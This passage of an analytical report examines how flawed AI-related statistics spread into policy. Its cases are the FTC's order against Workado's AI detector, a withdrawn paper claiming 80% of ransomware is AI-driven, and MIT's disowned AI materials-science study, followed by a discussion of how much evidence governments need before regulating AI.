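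The regulator's summary of these numbers is also imprecise. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss", according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. That is about right for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human text. If the students' figures of 74.5% overall and 53.2% on AI text come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human ones. It would then have missed nearly half the AI text while wrongly flagging only about 4% of the human text. The misses mattered most to the many Workado customers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, while a student accused of cheating would care more about how often the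 model wrongly flags human text.

The case ended in August 2025, when the commission voted 3–0 to make its order final. Workado can't make claims about a detector's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The evidence must be timely, so a test on 2023 chatbots may not support a claim about newer ones. According to the FTC, Workado must also keep that evidence, write to its customers, and report on its compliance after one year and in each of the following three years. The company didn't formally admit wrongdoing.

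The order came 14 months after the advertisements had stopped. It also shows that an outside auditor would have had to compare the texts used in the test with the texts the claim covered. An auditor who only confirmed that the 98.3% came from a real test would have approved the advertisement.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) came from groups that used AI. Two of its four authors worked with MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

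The 80.83% is the share of attacks carried out by groups that use AI, whereas the title presents it as the share driven by AI. If a gang uses a chatbot to write some of its emails, all of its attacks count towards the 2,272, including those that didn't involve AI. If the gangs used AI in a tenth of their attacks, AI would have been involved in 227 of the 2,811, or 8%. It would have "driven" even fewer, because some of those attacks would have gone ahead without it.

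The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the summary states that AI "drives" 80% of them. The press repeated the stronger version. Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025) stated that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers had used AI 80.8% of the time.

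The paper offers little evidence that the groups used AI. For Akira, a gang with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title calls the gang "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", and 2025 is after the period the paper covers. For DragonForce, it cites a page about an attack on one company. It also gives WannaCry, a program that spread in 2017, as a past example of an AI-powered attack.

The total of 2,811 is also wrong. Siegel and colleagues present it as the number of ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. But another table in the paper lists yearly attacks by the ten leading "AI-associated" groups, and its 2024 column adds up to 2,811.

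| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Part of the 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| All ten | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The attacks by the eight gangs marked "yes" add up to exactly 2,272, which is almost certainly not a coincidence. Those eight gangs carried out 80.83% of the attacks by a group of ten, all of which the paper calls AI-associated. The percentage leaves out every other ransomware gang and the 2,751 attacks that the same ten carried out in 2023. Even if the paper had labelled every gang correctly, the figure wouldn't measure the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI.

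The best-known criticism came from Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs. He called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing nearly every major gang as using AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan then took the paper down and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals' use of AI is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. If there is still no way to measure it, the paper had no basis for the percentage in its title.

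TechRadar had earlier reported that 80% of ransomware was powered by AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the same reporter wrote both stories, that the second doesn't mention the first, and that the first didn't link to the second. Anyone who found the first story in a search would still have taken the 80% figure from it.

Some gangs do use AI. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites leaked internal chats in which BlackBasta's members discuss using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, fix code and check stolen email addresses. The paper therefore correctly labelled BlackBasta as a group that uses AI, but that standard is so broad that most offices would also meet it.

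RUSI finds little evidence that AI has changed how ransomware gangs operate. It argues mainly that gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When a gang called Cl0p stole data from over a thousand organisations through a single software flaw, it apparently struggled to manage them all. A tool that finds more flaws would therefore add little to a gang's income. AI may help more with sorting through stolen data, and RUSI describes one gang that used a language model to find material to pressure a victim. RUSI has no count of its own to replace the 80% figure, but its commentary makes it unlikely that most attacks in 2023 and 2024 were AI-driven.

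An inflated estimate of the threat can lead defenders to spend money on the wrong things. A company that believed the 80% figure might first buy AI-powered defences, which the paper recommends among other measures. Beaumont says that firms that investigate break-ins mostly find stolen passwords and devices nobody had updated.

### The disavowed study of AI in a research laboratory

Anyone who added up the ransomware paper's tables could see its flaws. A study of AI in materials science looked much stronger. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given its teams an AI tool for designing new materials, in three waves starting in May 2022, with the order chosen at random. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered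 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, presented the study as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on research in a real company. People who forecast AI progress had been looking for such evidence, because AI that speeds up research might also speed up its own development. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* both cited the study, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, used it to argue that human-level AI could arrive by 2030.

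Two public institutions relied on it as well:

- On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented it to the US Congress as one of three case studies. The brief gave the 44% figure and didn't mention that the study was an unreviewed preprint.
- On 1 April, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in a speech. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, used it to argue that high performers gain most from AI on complex tasks, so that inequality between workers would probably rise.

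On 16 May, MIT disowned the study, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn because the author, the only person who could request a withdrawal, hadn't done so. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, prominent MIT economists whom the author thanks in the paper for their guidance, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what its review found, so outsiders still don't know whether the experiment took place.

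MIT began its confidential review in early February, before the briefing to Congress and Lagarde's speech. Universities have good reasons to keep accusations against students private until they have investigated them, but the delay meant that the study gained two of its most influential readers while the people who doubted it could not say so publicly.

Losing the study affected the two documents differently. The Congressional Research Service had reported that AI helped less experienced workers most in two studies and the best workers most in the third, and had attributed this to differences between the tools. Without the third study, all its evidence showed AI helping less experienced workers most. Lagarde had cited two other studies, on running a business and on investing, for the same point about high performers, so her argument was weaker but still had support.

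Even readers who trusted the study could have overestimated the tool's benefit from the headline figure of 44%. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the tool made research only 13% to 15% more efficient after accounting for the cost of inputs, but the briefing to Congress left this out. Forecasters estimating how much faster a given research budget would produce results should have started from the lower figure.

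In the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a physicist who works on computational materials science lists several warning signs in the paper. A single student had supposedly gained access to years of data from one of the few companies large enough to run such an experiment. One AI tool had supposedly designed very different kinds of material, including glasses, which are notoriously hard to model. Nearly every result was clean and statistically significant. The physicist admits to taking the paper at face value at first.

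Economists and central bankers would probably not have spotted the problem with the glass materials. The usual questions about method would not have helped either, because the paper described a large sample, random assignment and a sensible control group. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if it actually took place. A reader without expertise in materials could still have asked whether the company had confirmed the experiment, or whether anyone besides the author had seen the data.

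### Corrections and copies

The Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing on the day of MIT's announcement and added a note explaining why. Few corrections are as quick or as clear. A copy of Lagarde's speech from July 2026 still cites the study without a warning. The European Central Bank could add one to the footnote without changing the speech itself.

MIT posted its notices about both papers on its own websites. People who had learned of the results from a speech or a news story had no reason to look there. As a figure spreads, a correction becomes less likely to reach everyone who uses it.

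All of these errors were found because somebody complained or investigated. They show how figures go wrong on the way to their users, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would have to take a sample of policy documents, trace every figure to its source, much as Evertz and colleagues went through security papers, and count the figures that still matched as well as those that didn't.

### Official reviews and rules

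Governments can avoid some of these problems by asking experts to weigh the evidence for them. The largest such effort is the annual report by Bengio and colleagues. Outside specialists read its early drafts. A later draft goes to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide the final text and don't recommend policies. The report's principles, which the British government published in *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, also require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

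The 2026 edition distinguishes between strong and weak evidence. It calls the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities robust. For some other risks, particularly those that depend on future abilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It also separates whether a harm occurs from how often it occurs. For example, scams and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

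Bengio and colleagues treat cybercrime more carefully than the ransomware paper does. They write that criminal groups are using AI in their operations, but they don't estimate what share of attacks involve it. They also leave open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

But the summary of a long report has to leave things out. According to the summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities ordinary software contains, so the 77% must be a share of the flaws that the organisers had planted or already knew about. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think that AI would find 77% of all the flaws in a bank's software.

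The report also covers only research published before December 2025. The tasks that AI agents can complete have been getting longer so quickly that a careful statement of their abilities may be badly out of date before the next edition appears.

Laws can depend on technical claims too. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. The software looks for a deliberately added mark, unlike the detectors that failed on new deepfakes, which relied on flaws in the picture.

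Marking works only if the maker of a fake uses a system that adds a mark and then leaves the mark in place. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a system that doesn't add one, or try to remove it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fake videos carry a mark. A platform that labels those 900 has labelled most of the fakes, but the 100 it misses probably include the most harmful. Viewers may also trust those 100 more than before if they come to assume that unlabelled videos are real.

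### How much evidence should governments wait for?

A government might respond to results this unreliable by waiting for better ones. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may commit a government to rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide AI policy. It also argues that policy should produce more evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who examine those models.

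Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is valuable but warn against requiring too much of it before regulating. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more proof. A high standard of evidence also favours risks that are easy to study over those that are new or hard to measure. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to find out more about the risks.

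The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies reveal more, and Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 safety report. The sides differ mainly over what a government should do while the evidence is still poor.

Part of the answer depends on what the measure costs. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent harm worth L if a danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the rule is worth having on average when

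p > C / L

Policies with different costs need different standards of proof. For a danger that would cause $50 million of harm, a $1 million reporting rule is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%. A $10 million restriction needs a probability above 20%, and a $40 million ban needs one above 80%.

The same calculation shows when an inflated result would change a decision. Suppose a flawed study persuades a government that the probability is 40% when sound evidence would support 10%. The government should adopt the reporting rule and reject the ban in either case, so its only mistake would be to adopt the $10 million restriction. Real harms are much harder to value in dollars, and people who disagree about a risk will usually disagree about its probability too. Still, a government can often tell that a measure is cheap enough to justify on weak evidence, or so expensive that it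 should insist on strong evidence.

AI companies have already acted on something like the lower standard. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Active Site's laboratory trial later found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period, but this doesn't show that the companies overreacted, because the results were still compatible with a doubling of the success rate. That much uncertainty justifies keeping a safeguard if it imposes little burden and the possible harm is very large.

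The FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence for a claim before making it, so customers don't have to prove the claim false. With safety claims about advanced models, the burden of proof often falls on outsiders who doubt the claims, and they rarely have the access needed to test them. If a government waits for critics to prove that such a model is dangerous, the company that controls access to the model can influence how long the government waits.
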